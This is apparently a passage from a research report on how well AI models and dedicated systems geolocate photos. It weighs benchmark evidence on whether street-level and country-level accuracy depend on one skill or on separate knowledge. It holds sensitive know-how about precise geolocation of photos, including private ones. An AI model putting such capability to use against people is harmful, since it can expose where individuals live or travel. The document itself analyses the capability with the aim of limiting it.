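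"PIGEON: Predicting Image Geolocations" uses 100,000 locations from GeoGuessr, with four street-view images for each. It builds its map cells from small administrative areas, merging neighbours until each cell holds enough training locations, but never across a national border. Areas with too many locations are split around the clusters those locations form. The paper uses political boundaries because road markings and signs often change there, and because many boundaries follow rivers or mountains.

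In ordinary training, a network gets full credit for the right cell and none for any other, so a guess in the next cell is as bad as one on another continent. Haas and colleagues gave partial credit instead. The target for each cell was:

target = exp(−(*d* − *d*₀) ÷ 75)

Here *d* is the distance in kilometres from the photo to the centre of that cell, and *d*₀ is the distance from the photo to the centre of the correct cell. If a photo lies 20 km from the centre of its own cell, that cell's target is exp(0), or 1. The target for a cell centred 95 km from the photo is exp(−1), or 0.37. At 245 km it is exp(−3), or 0.05, and at 1,000 km it is almost zero. The network learns the right cell and the right neighbourhood at once, with the same parameters. Of these systems, this one's training comes closest to the one-skill view.

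Before this, Haas and colleagues had further trained CLIP, a model OpenAI had trained to match 400 million images with their captions. They generated the new captions automatically from facts about each location, such as its region, its climate and which side of the road people drive on.

In the last step, refinement, PIGEON started from the network's five most probable cells. Within each cell, it compared the new photo with clusters of training photos, chose the most similar cluster, and then chose the most similar location in that cluster. It weighted these candidates by the probabilities of their cells and returned the coordinates of one training location. PIGEON therefore used a retrieval gallery, but only after general inference had narrowed the world to five cells.

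On 5,000 street-view locations that it had not trained on, PIGEON named the right country for 92.0% and placed 40.4% within 25 km. At street level, it placed only 5.4% within 1 km. It also beat a leading GeoGuessr professional in all six of their games. Haas and colleagues removed parts of PIGEON one after another, and the table shows how much each of four parts had added, in percentages of test locations.

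| Part | 1 km | 25 km | 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for nearby cells | 1.3 → 0.9 | 24.1 → 24.2 | 80.2 → 82.8 |
| Four images instead of one | 0.9 → 1.1 | 24.2 → 32.5 | 82.8 → 92.9 |
| Training on captions | 1.2 → 1.3 | 34.5 → 35.0 | 93.4 → 94.8 |
| Refinement | 1.3 → 4.8 | 35.0 → 39.9 | 94.8 → 94.8 |

Extra images raised accuracy at both 25 km and 750 km, as the one-skill view predicts. The first three rows provide little evidence about street-level geolocation, because without refinement the system answered with the average location of a cell.

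The row for refinement strongly favours separate knowledge. Removing that step eliminated nearly three quarters of the system's street-level successes but left accuracy at 750 km unchanged, which shows one-way separability in a working system. But Haas and colleagues could remove the step cleanly because they had built it as a separate part. A VLM has no gallery to remove, and even in PIGEON the network's description of the photo remained detailed enough to find the street again if the gallery were restored.

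### PIGEON's claim about unseen places

Haas and colleagues also trained PIGEOTTO, a version for ordinary photos, on about 4.5 million images from Flickr and Wikipedia. They claim it was the first geolocation model to generalise effectively to unseen places. Their main evidence comes from a test set of about 15,000 street-view images that Clark and colleagues designed to cover the world more evenly. For 92% of the test locations, none of the training photos that PIGEOTTO shared with earlier systems came from within 100 metres.

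PIGEOTTO placed 65.7% of these images within 750 km, against 26.9% for Clark's network. Both placed 0.7% within 1 km. The comparison is not exact, because Clark's images were unpublished and Haas and colleagues rebuilt the set by the same procedure. The claim holds for regions, but the result doesn't support it at street level. The 8% of locations with a training photo nearby would be more than enough to account for all the street-level successes.

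On the 2,997 photos that Müller-Budack and colleagues used, PIGEOTTO was 11.4 points better than Clark's network at 750 km but 1.5 points worse at 1 km. If the gap at 1 km is real, a single general skill could not produce both results. But that gap amounts to about 45 photos and could partly be chance.

PIGEOTTO was also worse at 1 km on the older set of 237 photos, which Haas and colleagues attribute partly to the set containing only landmarks. That cannot be right, since Müller-Budack and colleagues say that only 5% of those photos show specific tourist sites. A better explanation may be that training gave partial credit for nearby cells. In the PIGEON experiments, this raised accuracy at 750 km and appeared to lower it slightly at 1 km, from 64 photos to 46. Such training can improve country-level accuracy while lowering street-level accuracy, even if the network has only one body of knowledge.

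Further tests on these networks would be difficult. Haas and colleagues never released PIGEOTTO's parameters, and Müller-Budack and colleagues have taken down their code and trained models because of ethical and societal risks.

### When a place decides the country

A model can also work from fine to coarse, recognising a specific place and inferring the country from it. Someone who recognises the Eiffel Tower does not need the road markings to tell that the photo is from France. If the recognition is wrong, the country will be wrong too.

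For example, two models matched Anthropic's photo of the "Stags Head" pub in Cape Town to the New Zealand pub of the same name and got the country wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 answered Wellington, about 11,300 km from the correct location. Claude Opus 5's reasoning became confused, and it answered Melbourne, which is about 10,300 km away and in a different country from the pub it had matched. Both answers fail at every standard radius, including the one for the continent.

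A model that did not know the New Zealand pub would have had to rely on the rest of the picture, and might have made a better guess at the country. Removing place-specific knowledge could therefore sometimes improve regional geolocation. Usually, though, the recognition is right, and removing that knowledge would take away a clue to the country.

One of Anthropic's Mythos models placed the pub correctly. Anthropic attributes these models' advantage to better vision and more knowledge of the world, which would help at every level of precision. The example is a single photo that the company chose as an illustration, and a model's written reasoning is weak evidence. But the photo does show how a name and the surrounding scene can depend on each other, since the name narrows the search to a handful of pubs and the model has to use the scene to choose between them.

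### An intermediate position

The pub suggests a position between the two views: precise geolocation needs regional inference, but regional inference mostly does not need precise knowledge.

Every street-level success also counts at country level, so the two scores are partly linked by definition. A model may still find a precise location without working out the region first, for example by recognising a famous bridge. The intermediate position is about ordinary photos, in which names repeat and buildings look alike. Suppose 16 pubs around the world share a name. Reading the name is not enough to identify the pub, because four bits of uncertainty remain. The trees, cars and road markings may place the photo within 750 km, which provides about six bits and is usually enough to decide between the pubs if they are far apart.

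Regional location depends less on precise location. A model can infer that a road is in Spain without having stored anything about that road. PIGEON first chose five cells, then refined its guess within them. If it chose the wrong cells, refinement could not reach the right location, but it still found the region without refinement.

The word "mostly" allows for photos whose country can be identified only by recognising the specific place, such as a famous interior. Results from Müller-Budack and colleagues' network give a rough idea of how many there might be. It placed 49.2% of photos within 750 km and 9.7% within 1 km. If every photo placed within 1 km showed a remembered place, and the network would have missed the region without that memory, its accuracy at 750 km would have fallen to 39.5%. For indoor photos it would have fallen from 26.2% to 18.3%, a loss of nearly a third. The real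 loss would be smaller if general cues could still identify the country in some of these photos, and larger if the network also recognised places that it located less exactly.

If this position is right, a developer could remove precise geolocation with a moderate loss of regional geolocation, concentrated on landmarks, interiors and photos with few clues besides a name. The removal might also weaken the model's other abilities, because knowing where a pub or a museum is has uses besides locating photos.

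The three positions make different predictions, though some of the differences are slight. Comparing models will rarely show which position is correct, because of ceiling and floor effects in accuracy. Removal is the most direct test. The row on internal representations refers to linear probes, simple regressions fitted to a model's activations to test what information they contain.

| Evidence | Separate knowledge | One skill | Intermediate position |
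|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of models | Street and country accuracy often change independently, sometimes in opposite directions | Both rise and fall together, except near a ceiling or floor | Models that are good at streets are also good at countries, but many models are good only at countries |
| Unseen places | Street accuracy collapses and country accuracy holds | Both fall somewhat, and street accuracy survives wherever there are enough clues | Country accuracy holds; street accuracy falls sharply but survives where the model can use names or street layouts it has learned |
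| Internal representations | Probes find the country and the exact place in different parts or forms | Probes find one map-like representation that gets gradually less reliable at finer scales | Probes find a broad regional signal, with details of particular places added to it |
| Removal | Either ability can go while the other survives | Removing street knowledge damages country knowledge about as much | Removing street knowledge mostly spares the country; removing regional knowledge ruins both |

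## Whether country and street accuracy rise and fall together

Published scores partly support all three predictions about comparisons of models. Regional and street accuracy often rise together, but some pairs of systems match on one score and differ on the other, and in a few pairs one system is more accurate at the regional scale and the other at the street scale. It is harder to tell whether these differences come from the systems' knowledge or from how they turn it into an answer.

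### Five models on the same photos

Anthropic published two scores for each of five models, all tested without tools on the same 6,000 Flickr photos. Four are its own Claude models, and the fifth is Kimi K3, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download.

| Model | Median error (km) | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 | 23.1% |
| Opus 5 | 181 | 18.0% |
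| Sonnet 5 | 384 | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 | 16.7% |

The models rank in nearly the same order on both scores, as expected if both depend on one skill. The exception is Kimi K3, which matches Sonnet 5's median error but placed about 1.7 times as many photos within 1 km of their true location.

Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 each placed half the photos within about 385 km of their true locations, a distance between the standard region and country radii. But Kimi K3 placed about 1,000 photos within 1 km (street level) and Sonnet 5 about 590, a gap far too large to be chance. Those counts are, respectively, a third and a fifth of the photos each model placed within 385 km.

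Kimi K3 found almost as many streets as Opus 5, but its median error was more than twice as large, at 385 km. On a straight line between Sonnet 5's and Opus 5's results, Kimi K3's street accuracy would correspond to a median error of roughly 200 km.

Both dissociations are partial, because a full one would require each model in the pair to clearly win on one score. Opus 5 beats Kimi K3 on both scores, and Sonnet 5 ties with Kimi K3 on one. The dissociations are still evidence against the strictest one-skill view, in which a model's level of skill determines both scores, since neither score is near a ceiling or floor. A looser version remains possible, because Sonnet 5 could find fewer streets without knowing less if it tended to answer with the coordinates of a city centre where Kimi K3 gave those of a particular building. Accuracy at 25 km would help to settle this, because city-centre guesses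 would usually fall within that distance.

Progress within the Claude family was also uneven. From Sonnet 5 to Opus 5, the median error halved and street accuracy nearly doubled. From Opus 5 to Mythos 5, the median error fell by about three quarters, but street accuracy rose by only slightly over a quarter. Much of this second drop in median error must have come from photos whose street Mythos 5 still could not find.

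None of these figures measures country accuracy, because distance alone does not show which side of a border a guess is on. The GeoBench benchmark, whose results Epoch AI reports, avoids this problem by asking for both coordinates and a country for every photo. Anthropic's comparison with people also uses median error, so it does not measure country accuracy either. Both Mythos models beat the 151 km median error of top-division GeoGuessr players, although the players saw Street View scenes and could move around in them. This is evidence of exceptional regional geolocation, but there is no human figure for street-level accuracy.

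### OpenStreetView-5M and its 1 km gap

A cleaner test would score the country and a much smaller area on the same photos. *OpenStreetView-5M* (Astruc, Dufour and colleagues, 2024) released 5.1 million street-view images from 225 countries and territories, which volunteers had uploaded to the mapping service Mapillary. The benchmark (OSV-5M) has 4.9 million photos for training and 210,122 for testing, each labelled with its country, region (such as a state), area (such as a county) and nearest city.

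Astruc and colleagues wanted to test what a system had learned about geography, so they allowed no training photo within 1 km of a test photo. Otherwise, a system could score well by recognising scenes it had stored. They also kept each continuous series of photos from one user in a single set, because a vehicle visible in the photos can reveal the location. GeoGuessr players, for instance, recognise Ghana by a piece of tape on the roof rack of Google's car.

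Because of this gap, a system that answers with the location of a stored training photo can never be within 1 km of the truth on this test, however good its match. The finest score in the comparisons below is city accuracy, which is much coarser than 1 km. If the roughly 70,000 cities in OSV-5M divided all land equally, each would cover about 2,100 square kilometres, the area of a circle with a radius of 26 km. City accuracy therefore resembles accuracy at 25 km. It can show whether coarse and fine scores move together, but not whether a system can place a photo on the right street.

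### One set of features, three kinds of answer

Wei and colleagues compared their system, DIG, with earlier ones on OSV-5M. Four of the earlier results show how differently country and city accuracy can vary.

| System | Country | Region | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 56.5% | 16.3% | 0.7% |
| StreetCLIP, zero-shot | 38.4% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| StreetCLIP, retrieval | 73.4% | 45.8% | 19.9% |
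| Flow matching on the sphere | 76.2% | 44.2% | 5.4% |

Regression beats zero-shot StreetCLIP by 18 points on country and loses by 14 points on city. This is a double dissociation, the pattern that Schmidt and Biafora say a single source cannot produce. Yet the first three systems all use the same image features. StreetCLIP is a version of CLIP with further training on street-view images, and it reduces a photo to a list of numbers. The systems differ in what they do with that list:

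- The regression system trains a small network on OSV-5M to turn the numbers directly into a latitude and longitude.
- The zero-shot system compares the photo with captions that name a city and its area, region and country, then chooses the closest caption. It has no training on OSV-5M.
- The retrieval system finds the OSV-5M training photo with the most similar numbers and returns its location.

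Regression tends to average the possible locations. Its training penalises errors in latitude and longitude, so when several places are possible, the safest answer is a middle value for each coordinate. Suppose a photo has a 10% chance of coming from one Portuguese town and a 3% chance of coming from each of thirty Spanish towns. A system that names the most likely town will get both the town and the country right 10% of the time. A system that answers with a point in the middle of Spain will get the country right 90% of the time and the town almost never. Each system does better at one scale, although both have the same knowledge. This violates the assumption in Schmidt and Biafora's argument that two systems turn skill into scores in the same way.

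Averaging probably explains why regression almost never finds the city, but it is a poorer explanation of why zero-shot StreetCLIP does so badly on countries. Astruc and colleagues tried different outputs on one smaller CLIP network, with the same fixed image features and training photos. Switching from regression to choosing among named cities raised city accuracy from 0.3% to 4.9% and country accuracy from 35.7% to 52.2%. Only the mean distance got worse, from 2,992 to 3,217 km. A system can therefore name cities without losing country accuracy. Zero-shot StreetCLIP's weakness on countries more likely comes from its lack of training on OSV-5M photos.

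Retrieval beats the other two StreetCLIP systems on every score. The features must therefore contain enough information to identify the right city for at least 20% of photos. Regression could use almost none of that information, so a low city score is poor evidence that a system lacks knowledge of cities.

Flow matching produces a second crossover, beating retrieval by 2.8 points on country (about 5,900 photos) but losing by 14.5 points on city. The method starts from a random point on the globe and learns to move it in small steps towards a likely location for the photo. Because it picks one likely location instead of averaging them all, averaging is not the obvious explanation for this result. Wei and colleagues attribute it to the use of bare coordinates, which treat two places as similar only if they are close together. In photos, a city block may look nothing like the farmland a few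 kilometres away.

### Changing the scale without changing the photo features

DIG tests this explanation directly. It also starts from random noise and refines it in steps, but it produces a code for a location instead of coordinates. A second network converts the code to latitude and longitude. The codes come from location encoders, existing networks that represent each place as a list of numbers, so Wei and colleagues could swap encoders without changing the photo features.

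One family of codes uses spherical harmonics, wave patterns that cover the globe. The shortest waves measure roughly 2,000 km from crest to trough in the coarsest version Wei and colleagues tried, and 500 km in the finest. Moving from the coarsest version to the finest raised city accuracy on OSV-5M from 9.1% to 13.9%, but country accuracy barely changed, from 81.0% to 81.1%. The mean error rose from 825 to 979 km.

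The effect is much larger on Flickr photos, for which Wei and colleagues also report accuracy at 1 km. They trained three versions of DIG on the same 4.1 million photos and tested them on Im2GPS3k, the 2,997 photos that Müller-Budack and colleagues used, and on YFCC4k, which has about 4,000 photos.

| Location encoder | Im2GPS3k, 1 km | Im2GPS3k, 750 km | YFCC4k, 1 km | YFCC4k, 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
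| GeoCLIP | 17.3% | 72.0% | 17.5% | 63.4% |
| SatCLIP | 2.4% | 72.0% | 1.7% | 64.3% |
| TTE | 3.9% | 73.0% | 1.8% | 65.0% |

Replacing GeoCLIP's codes with SatCLIP's removed about six sevenths of the street-level successes on Im2GPS3k but did not reduce accuracy at 750 km. Few published results separate the two abilities this clearly. The second network could recover 99.7% of land locations from the SatCLIP codes to within 1 km, so the codes were not simply too coarse to specify a street.

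Wei and colleagues suggest two reasons. GeoCLIP learned its codes by matching locations to photos taken on the ground, while SatCLIP and TTE learned theirs from satellite images, and a satellite image of Paris contains little information about a café menu or a museum hall. GeoCLIP's codes also change more over short distances, which makes neighbouring places easier to tell apart. Under either explanation, the system needs local detail in its representation of places to answer at street level, though a coarser representation is enough to identify the region.

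This is strong evidence that street and country accuracy don't have to move together. As evidence about removal, it has the same weakness as PIGEON's detachable refinement step, because the photo features still contained the local detail, and a VLM has no separate location encoder to swap out.

Astruc and colleagues changed the image network itself. They kept regression as the output but also trained the network to give similar features to photos from the same place and different features to photos from different places. They then varied what counted as the same place.

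| Photos grouped by | Country | Region | Area | City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grouping | 54.9% | 19.1% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Country | 66.8% | 13.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Region | 60.0% | 33.3% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Area | 43.7% | 18.9% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| City | 56.3% | 24.5% | 3.2% | 1.2% |

Grouping by country raised country accuracy by 12 points and more than halved accuracy for areas and cities. Grouping by area more than doubled area accuracy and lowered country accuracy by 11 points. The form of the output was the same throughout, so it cannot explain these opposite effects. Training seems able to make a network's features better for one scale and worse for another.

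Grouping by region or by city improved every score, so the trade-off is not a general rule. Grouping by area may also be a special case, since about a third of the photos have no area label. The fine scores are also very low, because regression is a poor way to find a city. The results show that training can improve coarse or fine accuracy while making the other worse, but that the two often improve together when the grouping suits both.

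### What retrieval adds

Systems that search stored photos tend to gain the most accuracy at short distances. *Pinpoint* (Chuzhoy, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrieves a shortlist of stored photos. A second network then reranks the shortlist by comparing the new photo with each candidate and with other images from nearby.

On YFCC4k, reranking raised accuracy at 1 km from 9.1% to 33.0%, but accuracy at 750 km only from 65.8% to 71.8%. Most of the photos that reranking brought within 1 km were therefore probably already within 750 km after the first stage. This fits the intermediate position, in which a model first finds a rough location and then uses specific knowledge to pick out the place.

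Reranking helped much less on OSV-5M, where it raised accuracy at 25 km by 3.5 points, compared with 15.4 points on YFCC4k. One of several differences between the two tests is that OSV-5M has no stored photo within 1 km of any test photo, while YFCC4k and its gallery both come from Flickr. Wei and colleagues attribute the strength of retrieval on the Flickr benchmarks to the geographic overlap between test photos and gallery.

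The pattern also appears when the system includes a VLM. In *Street-Level Geolocalization Using Multimodal Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), Qwen2-VL received retrieved material along with the photo. It beat the best earlier system on YFCC4k by 9.9 points at street level, 5.5 at city level and 3.1 at region level. *Locatability-Guided Adaptive Reasoning for Image Geo-Localization with Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a VLM trained to reason about a photo without a gallery. This VLM beat the leading retrieval system on Im2GPS3k by 3.6% at 200 km and 1.7% at 750 km, but did worse at 1 km.

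That last result is a double dissociation between two good systems, as the remembered-places view predicts. However, it compares a model with a model that has a photo collection attached. It shows that stored photos of particular places help most with streets, but not whether a VLM's own parameters hold its knowledge of places in a similarly separate form.

### EarthWhere

Qian and colleagues tested 13 VLMs, none newer than 2025, on country and street questions in the EarthWhere benchmark. The country test uses 500 road panoramas and gives four options for each question. Qian and colleagues excluded images with obvious giveaways, such as flags, and chose mostly neighbouring countries as the wrong options. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 68.4%, and o3 came second. The best open-weight model, GLM-4.5V, scored 43.8%. The other open-weight models averaged 19.6%, which is below the 25% expected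 from random guessing, so some may have failed to give a usable answer.

The street test uses 310 frames from geolocation videos on YouTube and the Chinese site Bilibili. Some require coordinates as the answer and others a written place name. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 also led at 1 km on the YouTube photos that require coordinates, so the top of the ranking did not change. But the country and street tests use different photos, so comparing them is a poor check on whether the two abilities rise and fall together. The YouTube photos are a better check because Qian and colleagues scored the same 89 to 96 photos at several distances. Their street results cover ten of the models, six of them both with and without web search.

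| Model | 1 km | 1 km, with search | 200 km | 200 km, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.1% | 65.6% | 86.0% | 85.4% |
| o3 | 54.7% | 55.2% | 84.2% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5 | 50.5% | 63.5% | 81.1% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.9% | 57.3% | 86.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 47.4% | 82.1% | 81.1% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 39.3% | – | 70.8% | – |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 29.3% | – | 68.5% | – |
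| o4-mini | 27.1% | 52.7% | 68.8% | 71.0% |
| GLM-4.5V | 18.9% | – | 70.5% | – |
| Skywork R1V3 | 7.3% | – | 43.8% | – |

Without search, the two rankings are similar. Their rank correlation is about 0.85, where 1 would mean an identical order. Part of that agreement is automatic, because every guess within 1 km is also within 200 km.

Some models with similar regional accuracy still differ at street level. Claude 4 Opus and GLM-4.5V placed almost the same share of photos within 200 km, but Claude 4 Opus found the street for 35 photos and GLM-4.5V for 18. The four models that placed 68% to 71% of photos within 200 km placed between 19% and 39% within 1 km. No model is good at streets and poor at regions. The intermediate position predicts this pattern, though a one-skill account could produce something similar if street accuracy rose more steeply with skill than regional accuracy did.

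The Bilibili photos, mostly from China, were much harder to place at street level than the YouTube photos. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 53.2% of the 47 Bilibili photos within 200 km, well over half its rate on the YouTube photos, but only one within 1 km. Differences between the two sets of photos may explain some of this, but weaker knowledge of Chinese place names and scenes would have the same effect.

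Averaged over the six models, web search raised accuracy at 1 km by 9.7 points but lowered accuracy at 200 km by 2.5 points. o4-mini's accuracy at 1 km rose from 27.1% to 52.7%, which suggests that it could already recognize many of the clues and lacked only the facts about where they are found. For o3, search added almost nothing at 1 km and lowered accuracy at 200 km by ten points. On the separate country test, search lowered scores by an average of 1.7%, and GPT-4o's score fell by 13.2%. Qian and colleagues attribute this to the test's panoramas, which contain few details worth looking up.

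More reasoning also helped mainly at street level. Moving from low to medium effort improved the written street answers by a relative 14.0% on Bilibili and 5.9% on YouTube. High effort didn't improve them further on average. On the country test, o3 improved by 1.3% with high effort, and GPT-5 got slightly worse.

### General strength and familiar photos

A more capable model reads signs better, knows more places and follows instructions more reliably. Country and street accuracy will therefore rise together even if they rely on entirely separate knowledge, so a high correlation across models is weak evidence that they depend on one skill. Pairs of models that match on one score are more informative, and those pairs do differ on the other. The differences follow no obvious rule. The open-weight model Kimi K3 found more streets than a Claude model with the same median error, while GLM-4.5V,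 also open-weight, found fewer than a Claude model with the same accuracy at 200 km.

General strength is also hard to measure. Bharadwaj, Vashist and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Fail?*, asked nine small VLMs to name the country in about 50,000 GeoGuessr screenshots. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL was right for 67.3% of them, compared with 74.8% for the 4-billion-parameter version. The larger version also did worse on a subset of OSV-5M. Formatting may explain some of the gap, because a wrongly formatted answer counted as an error, but a bigger model clearly does not always score higher on countries.

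The most serious problem for claims about street-level knowledge is that the test photos are public. Chuzhoy and colleagues point out that Im2GPS3k and YFCC4k have been available since 2017 and are likely to be in the training data of large VLMs. Memorised photos would raise street accuracy much more than country accuracy. For example, a model might name the country for 60% of unfamiliar photos and the street for 10%. If it has memorised the exact location of one test photo in ten, its country accuracy rises only to 64%, while its street accuracy nearly doubles, to 19%. Two models with equal ability could therefore appear to differ in street-level knowledge because one was trained on more of the test photos.

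The OSV-5M scores are safer, but the 1 km gap separates the test photos only from the benchmark's own training photos. StreetCLIP was trained on a closed collection of street views, so outsiders cannot check how many were taken near the test locations. Any that were may have helped zero-shot StreetCLIP reach 14.8% on cities. In its own evaluation on Flickr photos, Anthropic found a similar spread of results for photos taken after its models' training cutoff. Memorised test photos are therefore unlikely to explain most of the Claude scores, although a new photo can still show a place that was in the training data.

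## How much precise geolocation is recall of known places

A model can learn about a place without being trained on a particular photo of it. A photo of a café taken this morning cannot be in any existing model's training data, but the café may appear there in hundreds of older photos, in reviews and in a business directory. If precise geolocation is mostly recall of known places, a model's street-level accuracy should fall sharply in places absent from its training data, while its country-level accuracy changes little.

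Outsiders cannot run that test directly, because AI companies rarely disclose which places their training data cover. Researchers have instead collected new photos, replaced the list of known places in a system that has one, and edited clues out of pictures.

### Photos that no model has seen

For *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) fetched 1,602 Google Street View images from random points within 10 km of 1,563 cities, each facing a random direction. Because Street View contains billions of images, they judged the chance that a model had been trained on a particular view to be close to zero. But the model may have been trained on a view from ten metres further along the road, which would look much the same.

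Four of the 16 models had median errors under 300 km. OpenAI's o1 did best, with a median of 183 km. Eight volunteers with little or no GeoGuessr experience had a median of about 3,700 km. o1 named the right country for 84.5% of the images but the right city for only 14.2%.

These scores alone do not show that performance collapses in unfamiliar places, because the test included no familiar places for comparison. *From Pixels to Places* offers a rough comparison. One of its test sets has 6,152 street photos from 396 cities, manually filtered to exclude any without signs or other clear clues. Three models have scores on both tests.

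| Model | Random views: country | Random views: city | Selected photos: country | Selected photos: city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.5% | 9.0% | 82.6% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 51.2% | 3.6% | 66.7% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 36.8% | 2.6% | 66.9% | 26.3% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro named the country about equally often on both sets, but it named the city four times as often on the selected photos. The two Llama models named both more often on the selected photos, with far larger relative gains for cities. The choice of photos therefore matters much more for naming the city than the country. Scoring may account for part of the gap, because a random point 10 km from a city centre can lie in a suburb with its own name.

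Jay and colleagues also let models turn the camera and guess again, up to five times, on a subset of 319 images. GPT-4o's city accuracy rose from 10.7% to 15.7%, while its country accuracy rose only from 76.4% to 78.3%. This fits the idea that identifying the city depends on a few specific clues that a single view can miss. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained more on countries (7.8 points) than on cities (5.4 points).

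Giving GPT-4o the results of a reverse image search made its guesses worse. Jay and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant results, which suggests that the web has few pictures of the places photographed. If so, models can often infer the region of a place that rarely appears online.

Other new photos give much better results at street level. *From Pixels to Places* includes more than 200 privately collected photos, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's median error on those it answered was 0.7 km. Its median error on the public street photos was higher, at 4.2 km, so its accuracy on the private ones cannot have depended on having memorised the test photos.

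The model may still have recognised the places. In *GeoCloak*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that 55.3% of the photos in the same private collection prominently show a globally recognised landmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right city for 38.6% of the remaining photos, compared with 58.7% of the whole collection in the original study. The two studies used different prompts, so the size of the drop is approximate.

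Anthropic's check using photos taken after its models' training cutoff has the same limitation, because most streets look much as they did a year earlier. A stricter test would use streets built after the cutoff, or places that almost nobody had photographed or written about.

The investigative journalism group Bellingcat tested models on 20 of its staff's holiday photos, none of which it had published. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reprints Bellingcat's August 2025 report on the results. Each answer received a score from 0 to 10, with 10 for correctly identifying a specific place, such as a neighbourhood or trail, so the average scores combine country-level and street-level accuracy.

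A photo of a hotel on the beach at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel beyond the dunes, is more informative. Most of the older models named the right country but the wrong town. Many chose Scheveningen, a better-known Dutch resort that also has a Ferris wheel, though on a pier. A model would make this mistake if it inferred the region from general cues and then matched the wheel to the most familiar place that fitted. The intermediate position predicts this kind of error, but this is only one photo, and GPT-5 in its two stronger modes answered France.

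Only Google's AI Mode named Noordwijk. AI Mode is a search product, so it may have looked the place up rather than remembered it.

### Replacing a list of known places

The dedicated system GeoCLIP makes a more direct test possible because part of its knowledge is in a list that researchers can replace. It locates a photo in three steps:

1. One network turns the photo into a list of numbers.
2. Its location encoder turns the latitude and longitude of each candidate place into a list of the same length.
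3. The system returns the candidate whose numbers are most similar to the photo's.

The candidates in GeoCLIP's retrieval gallery are 100,000 coordinates from its training data, with no pictures attached. In *LocDiffusion*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced them with points spread evenly over the Earth, left both networks unchanged, and tested the system on the Im2GPS3k photos.

| Candidates | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km | 2,500 km |
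|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 from training data | 14.1% | 34.5% | 50.7% | 69.7% | 83.8% |
| 1,000,000 evenly spread | 0.03% | 9.2% | 33.5% | 55.3% | 75.3% |
| 100,000 evenly spread | 0.0% | 2.7% | 22.4% | 47.4% | 68.8% |
| 21,000 evenly spread | 0.0% | 0.9% | 19.6% | 43.8% | 64.3% |

The collapse at 1 km was unavoidable. The Earth's surface covers about 510 million square kilometres, so a million points leave one for every 510 square kilometres. Only about 0.6% of photos would have a candidate within 1 km, so even a perfect system could place no more than 0.6% of them that accurately.

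The grid is dense enough at the larger distances. With a million points, a typical photo has about 250 candidates within 200 km, yet accuracy fell by 17 points at 200 km and by 14 points at 750 km.

GeoCLIP's regional accuracy may also have depended on known places. The original gallery contains only places where people take photos, whereas an even grid over the globe puts about 70% of its points in the sea. The gallery therefore rules out most of the map before the system examines the picture. Wang and colleagues also warn that the test photos might overlap with the training photos, so the gallery could contain the exact locations of some test photos.

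Wang and colleagues blame GeoCLIP's weak generalisation to unseen locations. The location encoder learned only from coordinates that came with photos, so its output for other points may be unreliable. If so, the system could recognise a region from the photo but not match it to unfamiliar coordinates.

The effect of grid size helps to decide between these explanations. With 21,000 points, a photo already has about 70 candidates within 750 km, and any of them would count as correct at that distance. If GeoCLIP had lost only its information about where people take photos, adding more evenly spread points should hardly have helped, because the proportion in the sea stays the same. But a million points raised accuracy at 750 km from 43.8% to 55.3%. GeoCLIP apparently needed a candidate close to a place it had learned, even to find the right region.

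This favours the encoder explanation and agrees with Wei and colleagues' finding that GeoCLIP's codes change a lot over short distances. However, the two explanations overlap, since an encoder that works well only near its training locations depends on known places.

LocDiffusion, built by Wang and colleagues, is a useful control. It learned from the same photos, but it starts from random noise and gradually forms a smooth surface over the globe that peaks at the likely location. It uses a list of points only to find the peak. Replacing the photographed places in that list with a million evenly spread points changed the accuracy of a coarse version of the system as follows.

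| Points for reading off the answer | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 from training data | 0.6% | 11.1% | 44.4% | 68.4% |
| 1,000,000 evenly spread | 0.01% | 4.4% | 43.0% | 68.3% |

Accuracy at 750 km did not change, and it was nearly as high as GeoCLIP's with the original gallery. A system can therefore identify regions well without consulting a list of known places when it answers. GeoCLIP's regional losses seem to come from how it represents locations, so they are poor evidence that regional geolocation in general needs recall.

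The drop at 25 km, from 11.1% to 4.4%, suggests the list helped with finer answers. A photographed place near the peak is a better guess than an arbitrary point near it. But the test removes only the list, and LocDiffusion's network, which was trained on photos of the same places, could still have memorized those places.

Wang and colleagues also combined the two systems. A finer version of LocDiffusion proposed likely locations, and GeoCLIP then searched only the known places within 200 km of them. This raised accuracy at 200 km from GeoCLIP's 50.7% to 56.4%, but accuracy at 1 km rose only from 14.1% to 14.4%, or about nine more photos. Better regional guesses barely improved street-level accuracy, as was also the case when Müller-Budack and colleagues added coarse maps to their network.

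A VLM has no gallery to replace, so these results do not show how it stores places.

### Why a model's explanation is weak evidence

Jay and colleagues asked each model to explain its guesses and had another model sort the explanations by kind of clue. GPT-4o most often mentioned roads, urban layout, architecture and vegetation. Recognisable landmarks were among the clues it mentioned least, along with lighting and cultural details such as clothing.

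This seems to be only weak evidence against recall, because random points near cities rarely have a landmark in view. Jay and colleagues also warn that an explanation may leave out features that a model used.

Talreja and colleagues measured how much models' explanations differ from those of experts. The experts, three GeoGuessr players, wrote 800 explanations for 500 scenes. All three explained the same 150 scenes, so the researchers could also compare the experts with one another. Each explanation lists the clues that matter and where each one occurs.

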